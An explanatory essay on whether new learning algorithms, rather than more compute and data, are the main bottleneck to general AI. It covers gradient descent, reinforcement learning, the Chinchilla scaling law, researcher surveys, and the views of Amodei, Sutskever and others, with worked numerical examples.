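# Are new learning algorithms the main bottleneck to general AI?

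## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that can do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive tasks people can. Researchers disagree about what is still needed to build it. Many of them think that neural networks and reinforcement learning, the two methods behind most recent progress, produce systems that are skilled at the tasks they train for and little else. On this view, general AI requires a more general learning algorithm (the rule by which a system changes itself in response to data or experience), and larger computers will not substitute for one.

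Before ChatGPT existed, the blogger srconstantin (2017), in *strong ai isn't here yet*, expected that if human-level AI came within a century, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough, and that enlarging and adjusting existing methods would not be enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, still treats this as a main point of division. Some think more data and more compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) will carry existing methods to AGI, while others think AGI requires something fundamentally new. Much of the disagreement, though, comes from people meaning different things by "algorithmic advance", "bottleneck" and "general AI".

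### How present systems learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The idea goes back to the late 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a small network that changes the strength of its connections with experience. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, traces the development from the perceptron to today's language models, which have hundreds of billions of weights.

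Gradient descent is the procedure that sets them. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures the error, and calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in it. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

A network with one weight predicts by multiplying its input by that weight. If the weight is 3, the input is 2 and the right answer is 10, the prediction is 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.8, to 3.8. The prediction is then 7.6 and the squared error 5.76. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in this way. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes by working backwards through the network from its output.

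For many tasks, nobody can write down the right answer at each step. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead gives the system a reward, or score, for how it acts, and training makes the actions that led to better-than-expected scores more probable. Modern systems still use gradient descent to adjust the network, but RL changes where the learning signal comes from. "Neural networks and RL" is therefore more one procedure with two sources of feedback than a pair of rival methods.

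Ten years ago, AI systems were usually trained on a single task. In the early 2010s, the company DeepMind built Atari-playing programs that learned from the pixels on the screen and the game score, and each game needed its own newly trained network. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, as BBVA OpenMind describes it, studied the moves of human experts and then played against itself many times. The criticism that AI is narrow dates from this period. In *The limits of machine intelligence*, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) contrasted such victories with a general AI that could solve almost every task humans can, and VentureBeat observed that programs that beat StarCraft champions could not play a slightly different game at amateur level. The criticism was fair, because when every reward comes from one game, nothing in the training is relevant to any other.

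Language models changed the purpose of training. In pretraining, the network processes a huge amount of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is about 2.3 if that probability was 0.1 and about 0.7 if it was 0.5. Nobody chooses a particular task for the network to learn, but the text includes proofs, recipes, court judgments and computer code, and the network cannot keep lowering its loss without gaining some competence at all of them.

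After pretraining, developers now train models using RL with verifiable rewards, which is RL on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to one problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. If two of eight solutions pass, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes each correct solution more probable and each wrong one less probable, in proportion to how far its reward is from the average, which is 0.75 for the correct ones and 0.25 for the wrong ones. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. When training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. The model can still adapt to its current input, which researchers call in-context learning, but this doesn't change the weights.

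The old complaint therefore does not apply unchanged to pretrained models, which are not narrow in the way an Atari player is. Its modern versions concern the RL stage, the fixed weights or the amount of experience that training requires. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) offers a version that would hold however many tasks a model mastered. He argues that people supply the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, which leaves the model only simple computation such as gradient descent. If he is right, researchers should find that models do badly on problems that no person has structured first.

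### Four kinds of algorithmic advance

The most far-reaching kind is a new learning rule or paradigm that would replace gradient descent or add to it. The examples in srconstantin's essay are neural networks, dated to 1957, and backpropagation, originally dated to 1986 but corrected to 1974, the year of Paul Werbos's thesis. That makes two such advances in sixty years. Two cases are too few to support a forecast, but they show why someone who thinks AGI needs a third might expect to wait.

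A new architecture changes the structure through which information flows but not the learning rule. The same essay ranks architectures as minor advances, including the LSTM of 1997, a network that reads text one step at a time. The transformer, which looks across a whole passage at once, appeared months after the essay. It would have counted as minor too, yet the language models of the following decade are built on it. Gary Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting on a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, takes the remark as an admission that AGI is out of reach without such an architecture. In the quoted words, however, Altman predicts only a large gain, which could be well worth finding even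 if AGI would arrive without it.

Efficiency gains within the current approach are smaller and far more frequent. Better-chosen training data, better settings or more efficient arithmetic let the same sort of network reach the same skill with less compute. Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute the old method needs divided by what the new method needs for the same skill. If the old method needs 30 units and the new one needs 10, the gain is 3.

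Another factor is the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and what it sees at each step. A better harness can raise performance without changing the model's weights. *Position* (2026) argues for more work in this area, on systems of agents, because enlarging a single model brings diminishing returns. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, have always shown diminishing returns, but a gradually flattening curve does not by itself show where progress will stop. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) also treats paradigm shifts, the scaling of models and data, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself as separate pathways from AGI to superintelligence.

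The answer depends largely on which of these meanings a speaker has in mind. If efficiency gains and better harnesses count, algorithmic advances are frequent, and few people doubt that they speed up progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes even the scaling camp as expecting incremental improvements to architecture. If only a new learning rule counts, the claim is stronger and the field is split. Two researchers can therefore agree on the facts about recent progress while one says that algorithms are the bottleneck and the other says that no new paradigm is needed.

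### Three senses of "main bottleneck"

Some people who call algorithms the bottleneck mean that general AI is impossible without a new one. Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. Others mean that more work on algorithms would speed progress more than an equal effort on chips or data. A third group means that the necessary algorithm will arrive after everything else general AI needs. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, seems closest to this third group. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he thinks AGI may need "one or two more breakthroughs", with gaps in learning from few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning.

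A toy calculation shows how the three senses differ. Suppose AGI needs compute that takes 6 years to build and data that takes 3 years to gather at the same time. It also needs a new idea, which researchers can find only through a year of experiments on the finished computers. AGI then arrives after 7 years.

| What goes twice as fast | Years until AGI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Gathering data | 6 + 1 = 7 |
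| Finding the idea | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 |
| Building compute | 3 + 1 = 4 |

In this example, AGI requires a new learning algorithm, which is also the last input to arrive. Finding it twice as fast would bring AGI six months sooner, while building compute twice as fast would bring it three years sooner. A bottleneck ordinarily means the input whose shortage most delays the result, so compute is the bottleneck here. Data is just as necessary, but speeding up data collection alone would not bring AGI any sooner.

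If finding the idea takes 15 years, the search becomes the main bottleneck. The total is then 21 years, and halving the search saves seven and a half years, while halving the time needed for compute saves three. Much of the dispute is over how long the search will take, which nobody has a good way to estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which sets out a research agenda for the path to superintelligence (ASI), lists several open questions whose answers would change these figures, including how quickly AI research gets harder and whether training on human data limits a model to human concepts.

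The two ambiguities also interact. Suppose that in the 7-year case, a modest algorithmic advance doubles efficiency at the start. The project now needs half the compute, so at a steady pace of construction the building takes 3 years and AGI arrives after 4. The advance saves as much time as doubling the rate of construction would, even though compute was the bottleneck and the missing idea was not.

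### What counts as general AI

Definitions of AGI differ enough to affect the answer before any evidence is considered. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defines AGI as AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, and in 2026 he said the field was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Hassabis's definition requires every cognitive capability humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* defines AGI as systems that learn as effectively as humans or better.

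Brockman's version favours present methods because it disregards how a system learned a skill. If developers can train a system on enough kinds of computer work, they might meet his definition without a new way of learning. Under the Live Science wording, a model could have every professional skill and still fall short because it needed a million examples where a person needs five. That comes close to making a better learning algorithm necessary by definition. Hassabis's standard is so inclusive that a system missing a single ability would not qualify.

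A survey by the research group AI Impacts gives an idea of how much wording can matter. The group questioned AI researchers in December 2024, analysed 1,580 responses and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave the same odds for 2098. It is hard to see why automating every occupation would take another 56 years if machines were already better and cheaper at every task. AI Impacts suspects that the definitions and framing explain part of the gap and does not claim to know what explains the rest.

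### What researchers expect

The figure that sceptics of scaling cite most often comes from a survey of 475 people. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published it in March 2025 with a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. The question was about "scaling up current approaches", as quoted in an AFP story in Fortune (2025). About 76% thought this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as Landymore also reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*.

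"Current approaches" covers every method in use at the time, but press accounts often narrowed it. Live Science described the question as one about large language models. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* did the same, although the article itself refers to existing AI systems in general. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the association as asking whether neural networks alone would be enough. These are different questions, since someone who expects a new neural architecture to succeed could think that neural networks are enough but scaling is not.

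For the same reason, the 76% doesn't measure support for new learning algorithms. A respondent who thought AGI needed only a better architecture, or better software around the model, would have given the same answer as one who wanted to replace gradient descent. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% is probably a share of a self-selected part of the 475. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on AI with a physical body and, according to AAAI's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 36% those on public perception.

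The result is also old by the standards of this field, because RL with verifiable rewards was only beginning to spread when people answered. thezvi's *AI #196* records that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The same month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the measure was scores on well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Respondents who doubted scaling in 2025 because models reasoned poorly about mathematics were wrong on that point, but this evidence does not settle doubts about learning after deployment.

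In a newer and much smaller poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results in Romanian. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Oddly, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, which is more than the share who thought current methods were sufficient for it. Opinion may well have softened since 2025, but the two polls used different questions and different respondents, and with 103 respondents the sampling error alone is around ten percentage points.

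Experts have misjudged the promise of methods before. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013, just as neural networks were starting to overtake other techniques. Respondents could pick more than one approach that they thought likely to contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science was chosen by 47.9%, neural networks by 39.6%, and a method completely unknown at the time by 32.5%.

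People who doubt scaling today disagree on a remedy. Transformer reports that some blame the structure of language models and others blame how developers train them. The four main positions are that current methods are enough with more scale; that AI must learn continually and from little experience; that it needs symbolic reasoning or a world model (an internal model that predicts how an environment changes); and that compute and data limit progress more than ideas do.

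## The view that present methods suffice with more scale

The case for scaling starts from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation." The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off, and a more general method that could use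 more computation did better.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" supports the scaling view only in part. Sutton was arguing against hand-built knowledge, and he named search and learning as the methods that keep improving with computation. He did not say that any existing learning algorithm was good enough. A new algorithm that made better use of large computers would also fit his argument, and he now doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. The scaling view therefore also requires that today's methods are already general enough.

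Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends that premise. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". It says that clever new techniques matter little, and that the important factors are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps rewarding improvement as the system grows, and two factors concerning numerical stability. So by "scale" Amodei means much more than bigger computers. He gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and his hunch was one to three years. He said that pretraining and RL, together with the model's ability to learn within its input, "may just be enough", though he did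 not claim to know.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI was less guarded about how far text models can go, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, in April 2026, that "it is going to go to AGI". He thought AGI, which he defined as covering intellectual work on a computer, was a couple of years away. Other laboratory leaders want to pursue both scaling and new methods. *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a January 2026 collection of such remarks on John D. Cook's blog, quotes Hassabis as saying that DeepMind puts about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expects to need both.

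### What the scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence in scaling comes from a regularity in how the loss falls. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (essentially the weights), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a formula that researchers often call the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained to test it:

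L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text the model has not trained on, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the training runs. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. Many words could follow "she opened the door and saw", so even a perfect predictor would often give the actual next word a low probability. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data.

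Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or six per parameter per token. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less data, and the best split balances the last two terms. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that parameters and data should grow in proportion when α and β are about equal. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter.

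Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Suppose, in round numbers, that its irreducible loss was 1.7, that the other two terms in its loss were 0.1 each, and that both exponents were 0.35. Ten times as much compute then allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens, because 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10. Each of these terms shrinks by a factor of 3.2^0.35, or about 1.5.

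| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 + 0.100 + 0.100 = 1.90 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.7 + 0.067 + 0.067 = 1.83 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.7 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 1.79 |

Each tenfold increase in scale removes a third of the remaining avoidable loss. Over two such increases, the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 15.0% to 16.0% and then to 16.7%. These gains look small for such large increases, and the scaling view depends on their mattering far more than their size suggests.

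The law is an empirical fit, and researchers are still revising it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the original data and found that the published constants did not fit them, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Their corrected version supported the advice to grow models and data together. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which cut the error in extrapolating to bigger models by about two-thirds on one large collection of training runs. The exponents also vary with the subject matter, so steady returns on text do not guarantee similar returns elsewhere. The original fit for language gave data an exponent of 0.28, but *Predict before you train* (2026) found an exponent of only 0.06 for a model of particle collisions. Ten times more data nearly halves the data term with an exponent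 of 0.28, but reduces it by only about 13% with an exponent of 0.06.

### From lower error to broader skill

The formula contains no term for skill, but there is reason to expect skill anyway, because some tokens can be predicted only by a system that has the relevant skill. For example, a model that can add will predict what follows "417 plus 286 is", while one that can't will mostly guess.

Such tokens may be rare, which would explain why small falls in loss could matter so much. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and learning to add raises the model's probability for those tokens from 0.001 to 0.9. The loss on each falls by 6.8, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0007. A model can therefore learn a whole skill while its average loss changes too little to notice on a graph. Once a model has made the easy gains from grammar and common phrases, more of the remaining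 improvement has to come from such tokens.

Amodei saw something similar in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its predecessor, GPT-1, had trained on a narrow range of literary text and did not generalise well. GPT-2 trained on a broad collection of web pages, and when Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. Chinchilla offers more systematic evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. They found that it had lower loss and did better across a large range of tasks.

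Still, the link between lower loss and greater skill is inferred from experience. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one. For example, suppose two models answer the same two yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, so it gets one question right, with an average loss of 0.45. The other gives both right answers a probability of 0.55, so it gets both right, but its average loss is higher, at 0.60. Such reversals probably matter less across many tasks and large differences in loss, and the historical correlation is strong. But the scaling law cannot predict which skills will appear at a given loss, or whether they will include a particular missing ability, such as learning from a handful of examples.

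### The bet on reinforcement learning

AI labs no longer rely on pretraining alone. Patel's 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, says they are now betting on training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied reinforcement learning (RL) environments. An environment consists of a task, the tools for attempting it and some way to check the result. For example, the task might be to add a missing feature to a piece of software, with a thousand copies of the model each trying on an identical copy of the code.

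Proponents hope that models will acquire general habits of problem-solving along with the particular skills they are trained on. To earn rewards on long programming tasks, a model has to detect that its first attempt has failed, find the cause and try something else. The same habits should help with a tax return or a laboratory experiment. Amodei compares the present stage of RL to the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. RL began with narrow material such as mathematics competitions, then added code, and is now spreading to many other tasks. He expects this breadth to produce generalisation, as it did in pretraining, and denies that the aim is to cover every skill one by one.

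Patel is puzzled that companies are paying for environments that teach models to use Slack if models are about to learn new work as people do. He estimates that models are around a millionth as sample-efficient in training as humans. Amodei accepts that the gap is real, since people don't need trillions of words to learn a language, but guesses that it "probably doesn't matter". He places pretraining somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a network starts from random weights while a brain starts with much inherited structure. Patel also sets out an economic reply on the optimists' behalf. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses, so a $1 billion training run adds only $1 to each of a billion sessions. On this argument, the finished model's ability to learn within a session matters more than its efficiency in training.

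That reply works only if training can teach the skills in question, however inefficiently. Patel points out that a checkable result is not enough, because current RL also needs a great many attempts from the same starting point. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times but cannot rerun an election. Amodei is least sure about tasks with no easy check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but he says that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to others. Outside researchers can test this claim by training on one kind of task and measuring performance on another. Brockman expects AI graders to let developers check more kinds of tasks by scoring open-ended work against written criteria.

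### Problems that gave way to scale

Many people inside the laboratories find it persuasive that present methods will suffice mainly because they have heard the opposite claim before. Amodei began working on speech recognition at Baidu in late 2014, and he told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that people were always saying the field lacked the algorithms it needed. Later critics said that models could learn syntax but not meaning, or could handle language but not reasoning. He says that scaling up compute overcame these supposed barriers, and suspects that it may do the same for continual learning.

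Results since then have strengthened his case. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was reporting a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, up from 83.0% for the company's previous model. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Arguments from precedent have a weakness, though, because a list of barriers that scale has overcome leaves out the ones it hasn't. Amodei grants that some barriers are real, such as the need for data. Patel argued to him that researchers noticed the lack of continual learning only once models had become good at other things, so solving it might expose another gap. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose work in 2012 helped start the push to scale, has moved away from the view that present methods suffice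 with more scale. Transformer quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and saying it is now giving way to an "age of research again, just with big computers".

Whether the precedents support scaling also depends on what counts as scale, and reasoning models are the important test case. These are language models trained with RL to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. One reason to call them "just scale" is that they kept the transformer, gradient descent and RL, all of which already existed. Another is that, according to Amodei, their performance rises linearly with the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of tasks, much as pretraining improves with compute.

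Enlarging GPT-4 would not have produced a reasoning model. Researchers had to decide to reward the model for the results of long written reasoning. The Chinchilla law does not cover the gain from this training, because the law predicts next-token loss, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* states that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its next-token prediction at all. John D. Cook asks where the field would be if it had decided three years earlier that it needed nothing but more scale.

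Reasoning models are best described as the result of a new training method that depended on earlier scaling. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 could already benefit from reasoning in writing, and that this motivated later work to train the ability directly. Reasoning models are therefore good evidence that a large advance can come without a new learning rule or architecture, but poor evidence that developers can rely on more chips without new ideas.

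They also required steep increases in compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* observes that when OpenAI plotted the scores of o1, its first reasoning model, against compute, the rising lines were straight only because the compute axis was logarithmic. If every tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points, going from 20% to 80% takes a million times as much compute. Simply sampling many answers and keeping any that passed a check produced similarly straight lines. Later models can shift the whole line so that the same score takes less compute, but that again requires better methods or more training.

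### Whether pretraining still improves

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's internal record of how well its base models (models after pretraining and before RL) predict text. This record is the best evidence on whether pretraining has stopped yielding much improvement, as many people claimed in 2024 and 2025. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test material is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the models have not trained on. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the values are lower than in the example above. The third column converts the values into the typical probability of the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

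| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive written reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The improvement was very uneven. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after the base model. The sceptics of 2025 were therefore largely right about OpenAI's pretraining up to that point, but wrong to expect the stall to last, because the loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply during 2026. Microsoft then tested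 its MAI-2 Base on the same material and reported 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data, and it also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the numbers. I doubt that either problem explains the whole fall in 2026, because the models also improved so much on other tests in the same months.

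OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from automation, but doesn't separate the effects of research and compute. Brockman had said in April that the company's forthcoming base model contained about two years' worth of research. So although the series is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining had reached its limit, it doesn't show that scaling up the same methods alone would have done as well.

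It also does not prove that lower loss caused the new abilities. thezvi points out that almost everything about these models improves over time, so a correlation is easy to find. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss values. He also does not know the floor for this material, the equivalent of E. He expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger leap in intelligence. The arithmetic example shows how that could happen, but no published law predicts it.

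### The supply of text

A common objection is that the world contains only so much good text. In the Chinchilla law, the third term stops shrinking when the amount of data is fixed. With the round numbers used earlier, a model of unlimited size trained on the original 1.4 trillion tokens could never reach a loss below 1.7 + 0.1 = 1.8. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes pretraining as entering a period in which compute keeps growing while natural sources of data run out.

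Defenders of scaling reply that developers can get more from the text they have, most simply by using it again. According to *q0* (2026), *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that repeated text is nearly as valuable as new text for up to about four passes, after which its value decays. If four passes were fully equivalent to four times the data, the third term in the example would fall from 0.1 to 0.06, an improvement that developers could make only once.

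Other methods use extra compute to lower the loss on a fixed body of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, and ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose one network gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, while a second does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 0.92, but their averaged prediction is 0.5 in both places, for a loss of 0.69. Developers can then train a single network to imitate the ensemble, which is called distillation, so that they don't have to run every network. Because training many separate networks takes a lot of compute, *q0* instead combines snapshots from different points in a single training run.

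These are modest algorithmic improvements, so anyone who gives this reply concedes that compute alone will not overcome the shortage. RL is another way to address it, because a model's attempts at a task become training data, and more compute produces more attempts. Self-play did this for Go, where a program could keep generating games and the rules determined who won each one. For most other work, someone still has to provide the tasks and a reliable way to judge the results.

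## The view that AI must learn continually and from little experience

People learn most jobs without a supply of tasks that a program can score. A new researcher learns by watching colleagues, showing them drafts and noticing what goes badly. Some critics of present AI methods think the learning process itself explains this difference between people and AI, and that more data and larger computers will not remove it.

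### Sutskever's argument from generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made the case in November 2025. He told Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests but had much less economic effect than he would expect from their scores. A coding model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complained about the second.

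Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, because doing well after so little practice suggests an ability that isn't specific to contests. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but with even more practice, since developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers choose RL tasks that resemble the public tests, probably without meaning to, and that high scores therefore overstate general skill.

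Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. A few days later he clarified that current methods would keep improving without a stall but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The first claim held up over the following year. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply during 2026, and thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The second claim is harder to test because Sutskever has not said what is missing. He told Patel that he had ideas about the principle behind human learning but that companies no longer discuss such things freely. He also allowed that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case part of the gap would be due to compute.

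Amodei's answer is that RL will generalise once it covers enough kinds of task, which implies that narrow RL generalises poorly. Sutskever wants a system that needs training on fewer kinds of task. He remarked that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack most of the knowledge that most jobs require and rely on learning it. The superintelligence he imagines would resemble a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. A model trained in every skill beforehand would not meet Sutskever's goal.

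### Feedback before the task is over

Sutskever's most concrete suggestion concerns value functions. In the simplest kind of RL, a model may take thousands of actions before it produces a solution, and the score for that solution is the training signal for every action. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come when the model is only partway through. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, it estimates the probability of success.

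Suppose a model is trying to repair a program, and such attempts succeed half the time. This one fails.

| Action | Estimated chance of success afterwards | Signal from the final score only | Signal from the value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the error report | 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Finds the faulty function | 0.7 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Edits the wrong file | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Runs an irrelevant test | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
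| Submits the program, which fails | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

With only the final score, every action gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so training discourages the two sensible actions as strongly as the bad edit. Training can still learn to favor sensible actions because they appear more often in successful attempts, but this takes many attempts. With a value function, each action gets the change in the estimate after that action. The changes still add up to −0.5, but the bad edit gets most of the penalty, and the model can learn from it before the task ends.

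Sutskever thinks that emotions may provide some of the internal feedback that helps people learn quickly. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Similarly, learner drivers immediately sense how badly they are driving. These anecdotes suggest that internal feedback plays a role, but they don't show that it explains how fast people learn.

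Value functions are also an old part of RL, and Sutskever concedes that anything a system can do with one it can do without, "just more slowly". When Patel mentioned that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab, had reported difficulty judging half-finished reasoning, Sutskever replied that it might be hard but that deep learning could do it. Value functions would therefore make present methods more efficient by reducing the experience a model needs, but Sutskever regards poor generalisation as the more fundamental problem.

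### How much more experience machines need

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a range of 50 to 200 million. It also reports that a small open model, Pythia, improved from chance to 74% on a grammar test over about 300 billion tokens of training, more than 2,000 times a child's total. The gap is wider for larger models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes that a child hears 30,000 words a day. At that rate, hearing the 9 trillion tokens used to train one of Meta's Llama models would take about 820,000 years. Those tokens are about 90,000 times the 13-year-old's total. For the gap to be a millionfold, as Patel estimates, a model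 would have to be trained on about 100 trillion tokens.

These ratios compare different kinds of experience. Children see and touch what people are talking about, and adults respond to them, while models learn mostly from text written by adults. The models also learn far more facts than any teenager knows, so some of the extra text is used to learn things a child never does.

Researchers can remove part of the difference by training models on what children hear. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos recorded with children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but their world knowledge and grasp of meaning improved less than in models trained on synthetic text. This may be partly because transcripts leave out what the child was looking at.

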